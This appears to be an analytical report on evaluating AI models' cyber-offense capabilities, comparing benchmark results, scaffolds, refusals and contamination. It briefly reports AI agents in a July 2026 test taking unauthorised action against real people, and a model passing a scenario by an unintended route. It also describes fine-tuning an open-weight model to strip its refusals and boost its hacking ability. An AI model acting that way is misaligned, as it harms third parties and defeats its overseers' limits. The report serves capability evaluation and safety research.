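The line improved overall, but three releases did worse than an earlier one. GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex passed fewer of the older scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed fewer of the newer ones than GPT-5.3-Codex. A chart of OpenAI's best score to date would not show these declines.

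Even the 11 older scenarios changed slightly. GPT-5.2-Codex passed one, Leaked Token, through an unintended route, which OpenAI then closed. Excluding that scenario, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 7 of 10, the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking. The three releases from GPT-5.3-Codex onwards all passed 10 of those 10. OpenAI also fixed two other scenarios after GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets in a logging service.

The scoring rule also makes single passes and failures unreliable. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing a scenario, so it could easily pass in one round of tests and fail in the next. That may be why GPT-5.3-Codex passed Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.4 failed it and GPT-5.5 passed it again. A model whose success rate rises from 30% to 90% gains almost nothing, because it would almost certainly have passed at 30%. GPT-5.5 passed three scenarios that GPT-5.4 failed and lost none.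 If each of the three had been equally likely to favour either model, there would have been a 25% chance that all three favoured the same one.

OpenAI's other tests showed smaller changes over the same releases. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag tasks and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%. With 34 tasks run three times each, that gap is about three successful runs. By the time of GPT-5.5, the capture-the-flag tasks were too easy to separate the newest models.

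It is harder to tell how much changed with GPT-5.6. OpenAI treats all three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. It had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High, so the classification doesn't show how large the change was. OpenAI also assessed an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026, so a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is hard to interpret without the date of the test.

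### Claude Opus

The results for Claude Opus come from many different tests, and they more often compare two versions than a longer series. The cleanest comparison is between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the same 35 Cybench tasks, where the average score rose from 89% to 100%.

The update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 probably added about five steps on "The Last Ones". Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Opus 4.5 probably averaged about 11, because AISI later found that the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in a separate assessment. The estimate is rough because Opus 4.5 had fewer runs at the full token budget.

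Combining results from different set-ups would be misleading. Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task in Anthropic's tests, while the newer Opus 4.8 solved 74.4% in Kassianik and colleagues' study. That study had a spending cap and four more tasks, and refusals may also have lowered the score. Opus 4.7 has results on AISI's expert tasks and on ExploitBench, but neither published comparison includes another Opus model.

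Anthropic has extended its Mythos line with Mythos 5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the new release as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks.

### Steps within a line and gaps between lines

In April 2026, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's was Mythos Preview. The table compares the change from OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5 with the remaining gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The first two rows use AISI's results from around the launch of each model. The third uses results from XBOW, an offensive security firm, which measured how many flaws each model found for every one it missed. The values in that row are approximate and come from XBOW's chart, as reproduced by The Decoder.

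| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks, one attempt | 52.4% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| XBOW, flaws found per flaw missed | 2 to 5 | about 7.5 | about 11 |

On the expert tasks, one update closed most of the gap between the two lines. GPT-5.5's gain of 14 points has wide margins of error because the suite has few expert tasks. The share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts rose from 71.4% to 90.5%, or from 15 to 19 tasks if the set has 21.

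XBOW's figures also suggest that the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was at least as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. They imply that GPT-5.4 found between 67% and 83% of flaws, GPT-5.5 found 88% and Mythos Preview found 92%. XBOW adds that an agent based on GPT-5.5 often produces equal or better results at a lower cost when given more time, so the gap between the lines also depends on the budget.

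Exploit development is an exception. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws to run arbitrary code, while GPT-5.5 did so for none in the standard set-up. Two models can score nearly the same on short security puzzles but very differently on the later stages of an exploit, and an update that closes the gap on one may not close it on the other.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench shows how quickly a model line can improve on long tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11, and GPT-5.5 solved 7. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average success rate rose 2.9-fold, from 9% to 26%, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. The average attempt therefore probably cost about the same with both models, with the lower cost per success coming from fewer failures.

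### Versions trained for security work

Some updates never reach the general public. OpenAI offers approved security professionals versions of its models built for their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* describes the first full release, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a specialised model. BestHub's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives OpenAI's own figures for three benchmarks. The last column shows how many times larger the odds of success became.

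| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 1.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 1.4 |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 1.9 |

The gain was largest on ExploitGym, in both percentage points and odds. But the original ExploitGym paper reports 120 exploits out of 898 for GPT-5.5, or 13.4%, while OpenAI reports almost twice that, 25.95%, for a model with the same name. The 12.6-point difference must come from the set-up, the choice of tasks or the checkpoint, and it is nearly as large as the 13.6-point gain from the specialised version.

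On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, higher than GPT-5.5 but lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber. The specialised version therefore moved OpenAI from behind Anthropic to ahead of it. However, differences of 2 points can easily come from the test set-up, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

It is harder to tell what specialised training changed in the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* calls it purpose-trained and reports that it does not outperform GPT-5.6 Sol in every area. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that it also refuses far fewer requests from security researchers. A model that refuses less will score higher on some tests even if its hacking ability has not improved.

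OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape its sandbox. This shows that the model can help experts with difficult work. It doesn't show that the specialised training was responsible, because OpenAI reports no equivalent search with the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would test GPT-5.6-Cyber and a version of Sol trained only to refuse less, with the same tools and budget. OpenAI has made such versions of its models before, including the GPT-5.5 checkpoint it gave AISI.

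### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so its developer cannot control the later versions. OpenAI studied this risk before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as good at hacking as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

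The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero. They then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model worked in a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, but they blocked sites that contained solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

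The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both scored lower than OpenAI's o3, an older closed model. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Because the model scored zero both before and after training, it is unclear from these scores whether training brought it closer to success.

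Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, including training on successful attempts by a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on the professional challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% with 12 attempts a few months later, though OpenAI may have changed the challenges in between.

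According to the researchers, gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general tasks of this kind, so training it on 264 more puzzles added little. The model had also never refused a task in the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help. This explanation fits later updates in the GPT-5 line, where OpenAI credits much of the improvement to longer, more coherent work.

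Self-training raised scores on unseen tasks in a much cheaper study by Wei and colleagues, but they started with a weaker model and used high-school challenges.

The result is good evidence that modest extra training on puzzles would not have transformed this model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) goes further and concludes that even robust fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High level. This conclusion depends on how close Wallace and colleagues came to the most an attacker could achieve. Their training set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they acknowledge that their scaffold was simple. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, and weak fine-tuning would have supported that decision, although the researchers used the company's best training methods.

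The 95% margins of error are also wider than reported, because Wallace and colleagues calculated them from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90%. A gain of several points could have gone undetected. The result may not apply to newer open models either. A model that can already sustain a long attack may benefit more from security training than one that gives up early, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's gain on ExploitGym is consistent with that.

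## Do the gains in finding software flaws come from the model or the system around it?

Finding an unknown flaw in a large program involves choosing which files to read and discarding false alarms, and the software around a model can do much of that work. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it credited the model with finding thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. Two security companies soon published tests that bear on whether the model or the software around it was responsible.

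### Anthropic's claim and method

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple search:

1. Claude rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate copies of Mythos Preview each take one file, starting with the highest rated. Each copy works in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, with a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. It can read the code and run the program.
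3. Another copy reviews each report and filters out minor problems.

Human experts then check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers. In 89% of 198 reviewed reports, the experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the new results to the model, specifically to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, because they had used the same scaffold in earlier searches. Claude Code itself changes often, but this probably matters little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that switching to a year-old release changed Claude Opus 5's score on 45 hard software repair tasks by at most one task.

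Anthropic's best evidence about finding flaws comes from an internal test on roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at the third and fourth, and ten at the fifth. Spending per run may have differed between models, but a gap this wide at the top of the scale is hard to explain by budget alone.

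The most publicised discoveries are weaker evidence for comparing models. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. That flaw's age shows that people and older tools had missed it. To learn whether Opus 4.6 would also have missed it, someone would have to give that model the same thousand runs.

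### AISLE's reply

AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws using models from several developers. Its founder, Fort, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system matters more than the model. He gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the function from the FreeBSD operating system that contained the main flaw described in Anthropic's announcement. Each model got a single prompt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

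Fort argues that finding flaws consists of several jobs, and that one of them, recognising a flaw in the right piece of code, has become cheap. He does not claim that these models equal Mythos Preview. The system has to supply the right piece of code, which Anthropic's own scaffold does by ranking files and assigning them one by one. Defenders with a cheap model can also afford to examine all the code, instead of guessing where to look as they would have to with an expensive one.

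AISLE's record supports Fort. Since mid-2025, its system has found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects. Fort adds that Anthropic's models did not consistently beat the alternatives on the tasks that mattered most to AISLE. AISLE's record is good evidence that a system can find real flaws without Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show how many more the same system would find with Mythos Preview.

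The showcase tests support Fort's argument less well. Only one of eight models fully explained the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and the prompt included a hint about what to examine. Fort acknowledges that, because the models were given isolated code and hints, his results are an upper limit on what they would achieve in an unaided search.

The models also raised many false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the flawed FreeBSD function and the corrected version, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the corrected version in 12 of 18. Three of the six called both versions vulnerable every time, so their verdicts alone did not distinguish flawed code from corrected code, even though they had described the real flaw largely correctly.

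False alarms matter more in a whole codebase than in a test with one function. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. A reviewer would have 667 reports to check, only one of them correct. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on corrected functions, which look almost identical to the flawed ones, but even a 5% rate would produce 51 reports. Fort responds that false alarms are why the surrounding system matters.

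### Semgrep's test

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested what happens without AISLE's help. The test used the same two flaws and five models, with eight runs per model. In one version the model received the whole file, and in the other it received only the function with the flaw. The table counts the runs in which the model reported the right flaw as its main finding and gave a substantial part of the explanation.

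| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Gemini recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight single-function runs but did not give the mechanism that the other two described. Of the two open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 Plus roughly matched Opus 4.6 on single functions, and DeepSeek R1 did worst on the FreeBSD function.

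Semgrep concludes that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", and that reliable detection requires a precise description of how the flaw works. It did not test such a description itself and bases that part of its conclusion on the prompts AISLE used. Semgrep's own results support AISLE more than its headline suggests. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw every time when given the right function, although they missed some details that Semgrep required for full marks. Whether naming the function counts as a revealing hint depends on how easily a system could have picked it out.

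The whole-file results are a serious objection to Fort's first test, because Anthropic's scaffold also assigned whole files. But Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview, and eight runs can easily miss a flaw. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of its runs has a 66% chance of missing it in all eight, while a company that can pay for a hundred runs on that file would almost certainly find it. The comparison becomes less fair the more of Anthropic's thousand OpenBSD runs went to the file containing the flaw.

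### AISLE's whole-codebase scan

AISLE answered the objection about isolated code by building a scanner, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. The scanner sends every file through three steps. A cheap model writes a security briefing on the file, a second call looks for flaws, and each finding then goes through several rounds of review intended to reject it. The model cannot run code or decide where to look next.

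Fort first tried the scanner on two versions of the 1,653-line file, one containing the FreeBSD flaw and one with the flaw corrected. He had also used three of the models in his earlier test, so comparing their results across the two tests shows the effect of changing the set-up while the weights stayed the same.

| Model | One function, plain prompt: flaw found | One function, plain prompt: corrected code passed | Whole file, scanner: flaw found | Whole file, scanner: corrected code passed |
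|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The smallest model went from flagging everything to telling the flawed and corrected versions apart most of the time, on a much longer piece of code. Part of this change may come from scoring, since the scanner was apparently scored as correct on the corrected file if it reported nothing related to the original flaw, whatever else it reported.

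Semgrep and AISLE both tested GPT-5.4. It found the flaw in 2 of 8 whole-file runs with Semgrep's plain prompt and in 3 of 3 with AISLE's scanner. Since the model was the same, this suggests a sizeable gain from the system. The evidence is weak, though, because the companies scored findings differently and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06.

Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. He used AI coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one previously unfixed bug, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. The model calls for this scan, an OpenBSD scan and all the benchmark runs cost under $100.

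This answers the objection that small models need somebody to point them at the right code. It does not quite show that the scan would have led AISLE to Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw. Fort reasons that the scan handles each file separately, so a model that finds the flaw when given the file containing it would also find it in a full scan. But the finding would also have needed to rank among the top 30 or 40 out of hundreds. If the coding assistants ran on stronger models, those models deserve part of the credit for the system's success.

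Fort reports that the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had discovered, and he expects it to miss many of the more complex flaws the company has found. On the OpenSSL flaw he chose as an example, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3 of 3 runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 1 of 3, so the model mattered even when the system stayed the same. His published scanner results do not include the harder OpenBSD flaw.

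The choice of flaws affects all these tests. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, so other models can match it but never beat it on a test built on them. By contrast, a very cheap model was the first to find the 26-year-old FreeBSD bug, so it is unsurprising that all six models Fort tried also found it in at least two of three runs.

The evidence that gains come from the model is strongest for exploit development. Fort asked his models only to reason about exploits, not to build them, and he accepts that building them may depend more on leading models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview led by a wide margin when models ran in the same scaffold. AISI, which has nothing to sell, also provides some support. It called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models", although its tests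 used puzzles and simulated networks, not searches for unknown flaws in real software.

### Studies that cross models with scaffolds

Nobody in the dispute tested both Mythos Preview and a small model in each company's system. Researchers have run such crossed tests elsewhere, mostly on software engineering, and their results differ widely.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of software repair, scores differed by 27.4 points between scaffolds and 29.4 between models. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which covers three tiers of computer tasks, five scaffolds running GPT-5.5 differed by 4.9 points, while twelve models in one scaffold differed by 16.8. The range between models was about 3.4 times as large, which is closer to the 5.2-fold difference that Shi and colleagues reported. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected public leaderboard results for software repair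 and found nearly equal ranges for scaffolds and models, but their own experiments suggest that the benefit of a scaffold changes as models improve.

| Source | Range between scaffolds, in points | Range between models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, leaderboard results | 19.4 | 22.8 |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8.7 | 45.1 |
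| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 14 at most | 51 to 60 |

The last row is calculated from Liu and Han's results for seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The scaffolds' averages across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

### Why the results differ

As with the shares of variance discussed earlier, much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers chose. Liu and Han's seven models range from a small Qwen model that solved about a quarter of the hard tasks to Claude Opus 5.5, which solved about four-fifths. Four of the others are close in ability, and their average scores in Claude Code differ by only 7 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of those four, the OpenCode scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Someone who tested only these four could have concluded that the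 scaffold matters twice as much as the model.

A range also tends to grow as more options enter the comparison. *Agents' Last Exam* compares twelve models with five scaffolds, so the range across models would tend to be slightly wider even if models and scaffolds mattered equally.

Some scaffold results partly depend on how well the scaffold connects to the test. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored 19.1% with a minimal version of its adapter, the code that links it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a complete version. That 54-point gap is twice the reported range between scaffolds. A security test could go wrong in the same way if, for example, one scaffold had trouble reaching the target program.

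Many of the studies also lack reruns, so their results cannot distinguish a scaffold's effect from chance. Liu and Han ran the same model in the same scaffold twice, and 13% of the hard tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching to another mature scaffold changed the same share of outcomes, while switching models changed 26%.

Their rerun figure helps to interpret the 4.9-point range across scaffolds in *Agents' Last Exam*. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A disagreement rate of 13% therefore means that *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.065. A single score on about 160 tasks, the number in *Agents' Last Exam*, would then have a standard error of 2.0 points. The best and worst of five equally good scaffolds, run once each, would differ by 4.7 points on average. For twelve equally good models, the difference would be 6.6 points,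 well short of the observed 16.8. Chance variation may differ between the two benchmarks, but it could easily explain the range across scaffolds, though not the range across models.

Even a large test can give misleading results when each combination of model and scaffold runs only once. Liu and Han tested three scaffolds with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, running each twice. In the first run, the scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

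Some scaffold effects persist in reruns or larger samples, but they can change direction between models. OpenCode led by 14 points on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on Qwen3.8-27B. The most likely cause is that Claude Code asked the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not.

### Do better models need less help?

Hu and colleagues found that elaborate scaffolds help stronger models less on software repair. In leaderboard results, OpenHands, a full-featured scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenHands raised the odds of success 1.8-fold for the older model and 1.3-fold for the newer one, so the smaller gain is not just a result of scores nearing 100%.

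Liu and Han's own experiment is less convincing on this point. On 300 tasks, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. They cite a study in which scores from repeated runs of an unchanged set-up on a larger set of tasks had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. With that much variation in each of the four scores, the change in the lead would have a standard error of at least 3 points, about the size of the change itself. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest little, the middle ones more and the strongest hardly at all, so its benefit did not decline steadily as the models got stronger.

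The pattern reversed on less structured work. In ProgramBench, where a model must build a whole program from scratch, only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model cannot manage a complex scaffold, while a strong one can use it to organise long tasks. The same scaffold can therefore narrow the gap between two models on one kind of task and widen it on another.

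Scaffolds designed for weak models may behave differently. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini on puzzles about what other people know and believe. The best scaffold raised the model's score from 49% to 91%, largely by moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code. AISLE's scanner similarly uses fixed software to make the decisions that a small model would handle badly. But if a strong model designs the scaffold, the gain still depends on having a strong model, even though only the weaker one is used during the test.

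### How far the coding results carry over

Repairing software and finding flaws in it both require a model to read unfamiliar code, form a theory and test it, often in the same scaffolds. Liu and Han's results therefore make it less likely that switching from one general-purpose scaffold to another would explain a jump like the one on Anthropic's crash test.

These results are much weaker evidence about a specialised system such as AISLE's. A repair task describes the problem and supplies tests that a correct solution must pass. Someone looking for unknown flaws has neither, so much of the work is ranking files, covering the whole codebase and rejecting false alarms. None of Liu and Han's three scaffolds specialises in these jobs. In this respect, finding flaws is more like the open-ended tasks on which Hu and colleagues found that strong models gained most, although AISLE's rigid scanner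 is a different kind of system from OpenCode.

A component that helps in one setting may not help in another. When Hu and colleagues added compaction, scores on ProgramBench fell by 4.9 points for one model and 3.9 for the other, apparently because its summaries lost details the models needed later. Yet compaction probably helped OpenAI's models on long hacking tasks.

Shi and colleagues' 54 benchmarks include CyberGym, so their average reflects some security work. On a typical benchmark, three well-chosen tasks reproduced the ranking of models and scaffolds almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. On CyberGym the correlation was 0.75. This may support Fort's argument that rankings on security tasks are less stable and that no model is best at all of them, but it also means three showcase tests are a poor basis for ranking models.

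### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would run Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and a small open-weight model each with Anthropic's scaffold, AISLE's scanner and a plain prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for general tasks, with four models, four scaffolds and four repetitions of each combination. AISLE has published its scanner's code, so the main obstacle is access to Mythos Preview.

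The targets should be whole codebases with no hints, containing flaws that human researchers reported after all the models' training data ended. That would avoid favouring whichever company had found the flaws. Running the same tests on corrected versions of the code would measure false alarms. Reviewers should judge each report without knowing which model or system produced it. Some reports would describe real but previously unknown flaws, and the reviewers would need to count those too.

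Each combination of model and system should get the same budget, because AISLE's argument depends on how much code a cheap model can cover. Testing at two spending levels would be better than testing at one, since a small model might lead at $100 and fall behind at $20,000. The total should include the cost of human review, because otherwise a system could look cheap while leaving its users to sort through hundreds of false alarms.

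With 100 known flaws and moderate variation between runs (an average *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.1), an experiment with two models and two systems would need only about four runs per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction between model and system. If Fort is right, the small model in AISLE's scanner should find nearly as many flaws per dollar as Mythos Preview does in either system. If Anthropic is right, Mythos Preview should lead clearly in all three set-ups. The results so far suggest that the system determines most of the outcome on simple flaws and the model determines most of it on subtle ones, so the experiment should report the two groups separately.

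## What can make a newer model look better or worse than it is?

A model scores too low on a hacking test if it refuses tasks it could solve, and too high if it remembers or copies answers it could not work out itself. Old and new models differ in how often they do these things, so the errors do not cancel out when someone compares their scores.

### Refusals

GPT-5.6 Sol looked far worse at hacking than GPT-5.5, judging by its Cybench score. Kassianik and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and the other models below in July, with 117 attempts per model. Their software ended an attempt at the first refusal and scored that attempt as a failure. It recognised refusals from stock phrases or from the developer's content filter.

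| Model | Attempts refused | Score | Highest possible score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the model would have solved every task it refused. Sol solved all 11 of the attempts it did not refuse, but those may have been easier than the rest. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 9.4% to 100%, so we can learn almost nothing about its skill from this result. Luna's range is narrow enough to be useful, since Luna would have scored below GPT-5.5 even if it had solved everything it refused.

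After their account passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity checks around 20 July, Kassianik and colleagues repeated their tests, including the defensive one based on security logs.

| Model | Cybench, before | Cybench, after | Defensive test, before | Defensive test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

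Sol's score rose by 78 points in two weeks, most likely because it refused far less. But verification cannot explain all the changes, because all three models lost 12 to 14 points on the defensive test, where none of them had refused anything before. Something else probably changed too, perhaps on OpenAI's servers, and Kassianik and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to verification alone. Sol still scored 7 points below GPT-5.5 on Cybench, but Luna's score fell by as much for no known reason, so that gap is poor evidence that Sol is worse at hacking.

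The type of access also affects scores on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find and patch software flaws and counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% under its ordinary name, placing 40th, and 74.6% in an entry marked "CVP", placing 9th. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3%. Yet on AISI's Zero Energy range, Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol always failed. Vals AI does not explain each score, but refusals are the most likely reason Astra scored below Sol on CyberBench. Astra's average run lasted about four minutes and Sol's nearly eleven, which is consistent with Astra often stopping early.

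Some developers pass a sensitive request to a different model instead of refusing it. The resulting score reflects a mix of models and can be too high or too low for the model being tested. Vals AI marks these results and offers an alternative score that counts the affected tasks as failures.

The best control is to test a version that does not refuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute disables some safety filters and gives models open internet access. This carries risk, and the report describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Testers who cannot get such a version can publish the number of refusals, so that readers can work out a range like the one above. The score that includes refusals is the right one for judging what an anonymous customer could do with the product.

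Technical faults can lower a score in the same way. Six of the 117 Cybench attempts by the model MiniMax M3 ended in connection or similar errors, which could have lowered its score by up to 5 points.

### Contamination

Contamination usually makes newer models look better than they are. Competitors publish their solutions after a hacking contest ends, and each later model may have trained on more of them. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), which examines coding benchmarks, separates three questions that people often conflate: whether solutions were available for training, whether the tested system could reach them during the run, and whether the harness leaked them. It found widespread exposure but fewer confirmed incidents, so a published solution shows only that contamination was possible.

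Correcting scores for contamination can also distort a trend. On the Cybench chart that Irregular reproduces, older scores were corrected downward. Each correction may be right, but lowering only the early points makes the rise steeper. If newer models also trained on the tasks and their scores were not adjusted, the chart overstates progress. Every score should therefore be checked for contamination in the same way.

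Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing results on old and new tasks. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live competitions with previously unpublished tasks. The agents solved 6.3% of those tasks, compared with 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from 2017 to 2023. The live tasks may simply have been harder, and the models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now old.

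Lee and colleagues also instructed two of the models not to use prior knowledge of specific tasks. The number solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The instruction may also have reduced the models' use of general knowledge, which was permitted.

*AICrypto* (2025) found no sign of contamination in 150 cryptography tasks. Organisers had published official solutions to 85 of them, and models tended to do worse on those than on the other 65. This is evidence against contamination, but it isn't conclusive, because the 85 may have been harder and competitors may have posted solutions to the rest.

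A more direct check is to take away the tools. Kassianik and colleagues asked models the questions from their defensive test without giving them access to the logs. Both versions of the test supplied the answers to earlier questions, so without the logs a model could answer correctly only by using those answers, remembering or guessing.

| Model | Score with tools | Score without tools | Share of the remaining points earned with tools |
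|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 50% |

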